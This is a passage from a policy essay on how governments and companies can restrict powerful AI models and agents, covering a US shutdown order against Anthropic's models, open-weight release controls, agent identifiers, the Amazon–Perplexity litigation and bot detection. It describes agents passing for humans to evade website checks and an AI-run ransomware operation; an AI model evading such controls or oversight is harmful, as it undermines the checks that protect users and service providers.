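Opponents of such controls fear that a government with the power to stop dangerous models will also use it for other purposes, and the June order is considerable evidence for that fear.

When the order arrived, Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government. The Department of Defense had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the export order. The order may still have been an honest response to a security report, but the letter gave too little detail for outsiders to tell. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

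A government that has shut down a model once can influence the company without doing so again. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that the risk of another shutdown could interfere with the sale. A company in this position will hesitate to refuse the government's next request, even one unrelated to safety.

Central control also creates a single point of failure. In June, everyone who relied on Fable 5 lost it on the same evening, which was tolerable because the model was only three days old. If hospitals, banks and power companies came to rely on agents from two or three developers for much of their work, one mistaken order could stop all of that work at once. An organisation that ran its own copy of an open-weight model would be unaffected.

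Poorer countries would be especially exposed if a model were withdrawn. Few of them can train a frontier model, so their companies have to rent one from abroad or download one. Many companies in India use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and start-ups and research institutes elsewhere depend on Chinese models. An American order can cut off the rented models. Even Britain, a close ally, got no exemption from such an order for its own testing institute. The Chinese government may soon be able to withhold new versions of the downloaded models, and the people affected can't vote in either country.

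Political dissidents have a further reason to want a model they can run at home, because a hosted service can record what they ask. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get past the safeguards, according to its statement reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026). That is a sensible security measure, but a court or an intelligence agency might demand the records. If developers also had to verify every customer's identity, as a more precise version of the June order would have required, each record would have a name attached.

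Control over agents could eventually give a government control over people. Rulers have always needed large numbers of soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If agents did most of this work and only a government and a few approved companies had strong ones, that government would need the cooperation of far fewer people. Society may not be able to remove a government that no longer depends on it, whereas it can often recover from a cyberattack. Someone who takes this risk seriously could reasonably accept more crime and accidents in exchange for widely available models.

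### Replies to the objection

One reply is that controls on future releases would let most users keep the models they already have. Nobody can take back Kimi K3, and both Amodei's tests and the Chinese thresholds exempt weaker models. The activist would lose very little, because a home computer can't run the strongest models at a useful speed. The reply is weaker for companies and poorer countries that can afford a server, because they would fall further behind as the closed models improved.

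Open weights also spread power less evenly than the objection implies. Anyone can download K3, but a government that wants to monitor its citizens can afford to run thousands of K3 agents, while its opponents usually can't. Publishing the model could therefore help the opponents a little but may strengthen the government more. Amodei mainly fears that authoritarian governments will build the strongest models for their own armies and security services, and he points out that this danger is the same whether or not they publish the weights.

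A third reply is that governments already have much of this power and that laws could limit it. The American government withdrew Fable 5 without new legislation. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington intends to switch models on and off, Congress must set standards and a proper procedure. Days before the order, Amodei had called for something similar. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that independent assessment had found unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

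Such a law could require the government to publish its reasons, submit to court review and let an emergency order expire after a few weeks unless a judge renewed it. It could also require a comparison with models already available. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, that comparison would have weakened the case for the June order within days. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that a bill introduced in July would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents. Waiting for a catastrophe reduces the room for abuse, but the order would come too late for a model whose weights are public.

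Legal limits work only where courts can overrule the government, so they offer little protection against the Chinese government. They are also weakest in the worst case, when a government is set on keeping power permanently. The objection is therefore a strong argument against letting officials choose which companies or people may use a model, but a weaker one against a published test that applies to every developer and affects only the most capable new models.

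### Why it takes both Washington and Beijing

American developers have the strongest closed models, and Chinese developers publish the strongest open-weight ones. If the United States acted alone, it could keep a dangerous new ability out of its own companies' products, as it did in June. But people could probably get the same ability from a Chinese open-weight model about half a year later.

If only China acted, the effect might be smaller still. By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model is just under four months further behind the strongest closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro was at its release. Without new Chinese releases, people who rely on downloads would therefore be set back by roughly four months. American companies that profit from free models, such as Nvidia and Amazon, would also have more reason to publish better ones.

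If both governments stopped the release of weights for models above some level of danger, the delay could be much longer. The two countries together have most of the world's AI computing power, so developers elsewhere would take longer to catch up. France or another country with capable developers could still break the arrangement.

For now, the American and Chinese governments both have tools designed to restrict foreigners. The American order would have let Anthropic serve any American customer, and the Chinese draft places no limit on use inside China. By acting alone, China would lose foreign users who have come to rely on its models, while the United States would lose sales and perhaps part of its lead. To act together, they would need a common test for models that are too dangerous to publish, and a way to check that the other side was applying it. Amodei thinks they could start with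 biological weapons, because an engineered epidemic would threaten China as much as anyone else.

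## Restricting what agents can do once they are running

Even if the US and Chinese governments stopped all new releases of open weights, people would still have Kimi K3 and every other model they have already downloaded. Anyone who wants to restrict agents built on these models has to control what the agents do. This is possible because an agent needs other people's services for most tasks, and cloud companies, websites, banks and email providers can each refuse to serve it.

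### Who can refuse a self-hosted agent

Suppose a shopkeeper downloads an open-weight model and connects it to OpenClaw. She wants the agent to buy stock from an online wholesaler every week and email her customers about new arrivals. She rents a server for it and gives it her password for the wholesaler's site, a payment card and access to her email.

A cloud company knows who pays for a server and which chips the customer has rented, but it usually doesn't know what the customer runs on them. If someone runs a small model on their own graphics card instead, there is no cloud company to refuse them service.

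The wholesaler can refuse the login, but the agent is using a real customer's password, so this would block the customer too. To keep out only agents, the wholesaler has to work out from the visitor's behaviour or connection that no person is at the keyboard.

The bank is in a better position because it knows the account holder, the payee, the amount and what she normally spends. It can ask her to confirm an unusual payment even if it can't tell whether she or a program started it. The email company can likewise limit how many messages each account sends. Google allows an ordinary Gmail account about 500 emails a day, so an agent would need 2,000 accounts to send a million in a day.

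| Step | Who can refuse | What they need to know | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download a model | Hosting site | What the model is for and who wants it | Mostly voluntary |
| Rent a server | Cloud company | Who the customer is and what the chips will do | Strict checks for some very large customers |
| Log in | Website | Whether the visitor is an agent, and whose | Common, but unreliable |
| Pay | Bank or card company | Account holder, payee and amount | Routine |
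| Send messages | Email or messaging company | Number of messages and complaints | Routine |

The checks on payments and messages are the most dependable because they work the same way for people and agents, but it matters who does the checking. Happe and colleagues point out that human approval protects against an agent's mistakes but not against a malicious owner, who will approve the attack. The shopkeeper's confirmation protects her from her own agent. But if a fraudster's agent persuades a pensioner to send the fraudster money, the pensioner's bank has to catch it.

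### Customer checks and duties on hosts

Banks in most countries must verify who their customers are. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to do the same for foreign customers and to report those training large models. The department's November 2026 rule on rented chips makes suppliers investigate some customers, but its limit equals about 750 H100s, while the shopkeeper needs one server at most.

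A government could extend identity checks to everyone who rents even one accelerator. This would help investigators trace an agent after a crime. It would also obstruct agents that try to rent servers for themselves, since agents had trouble with identity checks in tests. It would do less against a criminal with stolen documents, and it wouldn't help the cloud company identify which of its verified customers were doing something harmful.

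Sites that host models for download have fewer legal duties. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to let people report illegal content, and a host can become liable if it knows about such content and leaves it up. But a model that doesn't refuse requests is usually legal. A narrower approach is to ban models made for a particular crime. In 2025, the British government introduced a bill to outlaw AI tools designed to produce images of child sexual abuse, which would give hosts a clear reason to remove them.

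Özcan and colleagues suggest that some future weights might be available only to verified users with approved purposes, much as researchers apply for access to medical databases. This remains a proposal, and it would be hard to enforce because users who have downloaded a model can give copies to others, whereas a medical database can log every query. One careless or dishonest user could make the model public.

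### Identifiers for agents

A website could treat agents differently if it knew which visitors were agents and who was responsible for them. A digital signature can provide this information. The company behind an agent publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published key. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent has signed its requests this way since 2025.

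In 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced schemes that give an approved agent a substitute card number, which the customer can limit to certain purchases or amounts. The agent never holds the real card number, and the bank can see that an agent made the payment.

A signature shows who holds the key, but not whether the agent will behave well. What the identifier refers to also matters. Hu and Rong cite research showing that human ideas of identity fit agents poorly, because someone can copy an agent, edit it or run many versions at once. An identifier that names a responsible person or company avoids this problem. Under a system known as "Know Your Agent", the identifier names only a cryptocurrency wallet, which may let investigators trace the agent's money without revealing the person behind it.

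Agent identifiers are voluntary, so they mainly help honest users' agents gain access. A shopkeeper might register her agent so that a wholesaler's website doesn't block it. A fraudster would leave his agent unregistered and have it pose as a person. Websites can restrict his agent only if they also ask visitors who claim to be human for some evidence that they are.

### Amazon against Perplexity

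Amazon has tried to keep shopping agents out of its store. One of these agents is built into Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, and can use a customer's Amazon account to find and buy goods. Amazon tried technical blocks and a letter telling Perplexity to stop. When neither worked, it sued the company in November 2025.

The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, which forbids access to a computer without authorisation. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a 2016 precedent that favoured Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had ruled that Facebook could revoke another company's access even though Facebook's users had willingly shared their passwords with that company.

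In March 2026, a district judge temporarily barred the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's password-protected pages. According to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*, she found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon".

The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August, for reasons set out in WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Comet runs on the user's computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. It also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. On 10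 September, the court rejected Amazon's attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The digital-rights group EFF welcomed the ruling as legally and technically correct. It is awkward for anyone who wants to restrict agents, though, because the hacking law may be stricter on hosted agents, which a developer can monitor and stop, than on agents beyond any developer's control. A developer might still be liable if it runs the agent on its own servers and the agent connects to websites from there, so WSGR Data Advisor advises AI companies to avoid direct connections to other companies' sites. If the shopkeeper hosts her own agent, the wholesaler can sue only her.

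The case continues. The appeals court left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the court also didn't rule out treating a developer with enough control over its agent as the one who gains access. In September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

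At a hearing on 20 November, the judge in Amazon's suit against Perplexity indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December she cut parts of the suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

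### Blocking without a court

Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* suggests that websites may now have to rely on their terms of service and technical blocks. Amazon used both in September against Muse, Meta's new assistant. Customers who used Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the service.

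Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse keeps these details in secure storage and can't see passwords. Amazon recognised Muse even though it didn't identify itself, so a large website can detect at least some undeclared agents. Muse was probably easier to recognise because it is a mass-market product that visits in much the same way for many customers. A single self-hosted agent with unusual software would give Amazon much less evidence to detect it by.

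The dispute also shows that websites block agents for commercial reasons. Amazon also objected that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. A shop loses influence over what customers buy if an agent does the browsing. This may be a legitimate business concern, but it has little to do with whether the agent is dangerous, and a shop might block a harmless agent that compares prices while allowing a harmful one that spends money.

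### Who is liable for an agent's actions

Much of the law already treats an agent as its user's tool. Nearly every American state has adopted a model law from 1999 under which two programs can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed their actions. If the shopkeeper's agent orders 500 lamps when she wanted 50, she may have to pay for all 500, although other rules on mistakes could help her. That risk gives her a reason to set the agent a spending limit, whichever AI model she uses.

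When an agent accidentally harms someone who has no contract with the person running it, the victim generally has to show that the person running the agent was careless. This is hard when even that person can't explain why the agent acted as it did. In 2022, the European Commission proposed making such claims easier to prove, but it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The EU's new product liability rules cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026, but they exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Someone harmed by an agent built from such software may be able to sue only the person who ran the agent.

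Liability has little effect on an owner who is anonymous, bankrupt or in a country that won't enforce the judgment. Hu and Rong therefore want to build rules into the systems that agents use, so that enforcement doesn't depend on finding a responsible person. For example, a shared cryptocurrency wallet can require several people's keys before it releases money, so an agent that holds only one key can't spend the money alone, whatever model it runs on. But this protection depends on someone choosing such a wallet, which a criminal wouldn't do.

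### China's limits on OpenClaw

An employer can restrict an agent without its developers' cooperation. In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office computers. The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* cites people familiar with the notices who said that some employees also couldn't install it on personal phones that used the company's network. One said that the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required approval before use, and some required staff to report existing installations for security teams to check.

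For other users, a government vulnerability database published advice on running OpenClaw more safely. The advice was to install only the latest official version, give the agent as few permissions as possible, keep its activity logs switched on and avoid skills that ask for passwords.

Meanwhile, local governments were promoting the same program. Shenzhen's Longgang district proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan ($289,000) for OpenClaw applications, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. The two policies are at least partly compatible, because a bank holds data and controls payments that an attacker could reach through an agent, while a start-up experimenting with its own files puts much less at risk.

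China could restrict OpenClaw in this way without recalling the program or identifying every user, because employers own the computers, run the networks and can dismiss staff who disobey. But there is no public evidence of how many employees complied, and the method protects only the institutions that use it. A bank that bans OpenClaw in its own offices can still receive fraudulent requests from someone else's agent.

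### Investigating criminal use

The police can ask the developer of a closed model for records of a suspect's use, but if the suspect ran a model on his own computer, the only records may be there. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, argues that Britain should clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminals use them routinely. It recommends that the police, policymakers and researchers also set up the necessary relationships and guidance by then.

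Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 already lets the authorities obtain warrants to intercept communications or secretly access a suspect's computer. Interception helps little when the suspect's conversation with the model never leaves his computer. Accessing the computer could reveal the agent's instructions and logs, but investigators must first know whose it is. The agent's emails, payments and rented servers can lead them to the suspect, so the companies that provide these services can help investigators even when they don't refuse to serve the agent.

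RUSI notes that most documented criminal use has involved closed models. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI reported disrupting a scam network in Cambodia that had used ChatGPT for romance and investment fraud. The pattern is weak evidence that criminals prefer closed models, because the developers of those models can see misuse and report it, while nobody can count the misuse of open models on private computers.

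Techniques for tracing a model, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares to fingerprinting, could supply further clues. The police can also go after the criminals' other equipment. Wilson and Uren, in *Open weight models make the Mythos debate moot*, think it is too late to keep AI's hacking abilities from criminals. They discuss Operation Endgame, a multinational police operation against cybercrime, which has been successful but must continue because criminal businesses recover.

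### Using the delay to build defences

If dangerous capabilities will spread anyway, governments could focus mainly on making them less damaging. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues for this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Because the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly, she thinks attempts to prevent its spread would have to become more and more intrusive. She proposes preparing during the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.

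For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws that hackers could exploit, and a new model finds each one with a probability of 80% in a thorough search. If the developer gets the model first, it can find and fix about 80 of them. An attacker who later runs the same model would find about 16 of the remaining 20, or fewer if the model tends to miss the same flaws each time. Without the developer's head start, the attacker would have found about 80. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why a delay of even a few months can be valuable.

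Only people who install the corrected version benefit. A hospital whose scanner no longer gets updates from its maker remains exposed to all the old flaws, and attackers can study a published correction to learn what it fixed. A government that wants to use the buffer therefore has to help such organisations replace or isolate old equipment, which costs more and takes longer than having an AI model search for flaws.

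In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model often lacks the information to determine whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email, for example, may be marketing or part of a fraud. The email system has more information, such as who sent the message, how many other people received it and where its links lead. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be downstream of the model, in systems such as email.

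Defenders need capable models too. When closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack, it had to use open-weight ones, which were available immediately. This supports giving defenders access more clearly than publishing weights. A developer could also provide access by approving security teams in advance and giving them a version with fewer filters. But this would help only the teams that had applied before an attack, and a small company might not think to apply or might fail the vetting.

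Earlier attempts to control hacking tools caused similar trouble. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, added intrusion software to their control list. Happe and colleagues recount that the controls hindered ordinary security work, such as sharing vulnerability information across borders, and that governments narrowed them after researchers and companies protested.

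### When attackers have the advantage

Resilience works best if defenders can act faster than a capability spreads. Happe and colleagues expect AI agents to favour attackers in the short term, even if the agents eventually make good security available to more people. Their paper cites JadePuffer, from July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model. An attacker can start using a better model on the day of its release, while a company may have to test a fix before installing it on thousands of machines.

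Biological attacks are harder still to defend against. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. Almost 11 months was exceptionally fast, but it is longer than the six to eight months by which open-weight models probably trail closed ones on long tasks. Defenders also cannot prepare a vaccine in advance without knowing which virus an attacker will choose. Amodei's worry about engineered viruses rests on this difference in speed.

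Some biological defences, such as better ventilation, stocks of masks and early detection through sewage monitoring, work against many diseases and don't depend on knowing the virus in advance. Governments could improve all of these before a dangerous capability spreads, but refitting a country's buildings would take many years.

The physical steps in making a weapon can also be controlled. Happe and colleagues contrast the high cost of setting up a biology laboratory with the very low cost of running a hacking agent. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of companies that make DNA to order, already screen their customers and the sequences they request. This screening works whether the customer got advice from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook. However, not every supplier belongs to the group, and someone who already has the materials doesn't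 need to order them.

Resilience is a weaker substitute for withholding models against biological attacks than against fraud or hacking. A bank can reimburse a defrauded customer and improve its filters the next day, but nobody can undo an epidemic. Even if a defence stops 99 attackers out of 100, the remaining attacker may still start one.

### Agents that pass for people

Many restrictions on agents' actions depend on telling agents and people apart, but even an accurate test can block more people than agents when agents are a small share of visitors. Suppose a website has a million visits a day, of which 10,000 are by agents. A test that catches 95% of the agents and mistakes only 1% of people for agents would block 9,500 agents and 9,900 people. A less strict test would block fewer people but let more agents through.

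Agents are also getting better at solving the puzzles and imitating the behaviour that websites use to recognise humans. If these methods stop working, websites may ask visitors to prove they are human. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues propose a way to do this in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person and gives them one credential. The person can then prove cryptographically to a website that they hold a valid credential without revealing their name, and two websites can't tell that the same person visited both.

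A person can still lend such a credential to an agent. The credential can limit how many accounts one person opens, which would hamper someone who wanted 2,000 email accounts. But people without a credential could lose access to much of the internet, and a government that issued the credentials could refuse them to its critics.

Ordinary identity checks reveal more about users. If cloud companies, websites and email services all verified their users, a leak or a court order could expose what someone had read, written and bought. Dissidents who run a model at home to avoid surveillance would still have to identify themselves whenever their agents went online. Criminals would often get around the checks by buying stolen accounts.

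Foreign companies may also decline to check their customers. A British rule on cloud companies doesn't bind a seller in a country without such a rule, and an agent can use a foreign server as easily as a local one. Domestic companies can block traffic or payments from careless providers, but this also cuts off those providers' honest customers. Payments give governments more influence than servers do, because a foreign bank that wants to deal in dollars or euros usually has to satisfy American or European authorities. Cryptocurrency weakens that influence until its owner wants to exchange it for ordinary money.

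In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly concedes that it expects sophisticated actors to evade limits on models. It wants regulators to focus on capability, risk and enforceable controls, while institutions adapt to the wide availability of powerful AI tools.

Rules built into payment systems and other infrastructure can also be hard to challenge. If a bank clerk wrongly refuses a payment, the customer can argue with the clerk or complain to a manager. If the payment system makes the transaction impossible, there may be nobody to persuade. Hu and Rong therefore set four conditions for this kind of control: it must have legitimate authority, people must be able to see how it works, they must be able to contest it, and it mustn't give anyone arbitrary power over them.
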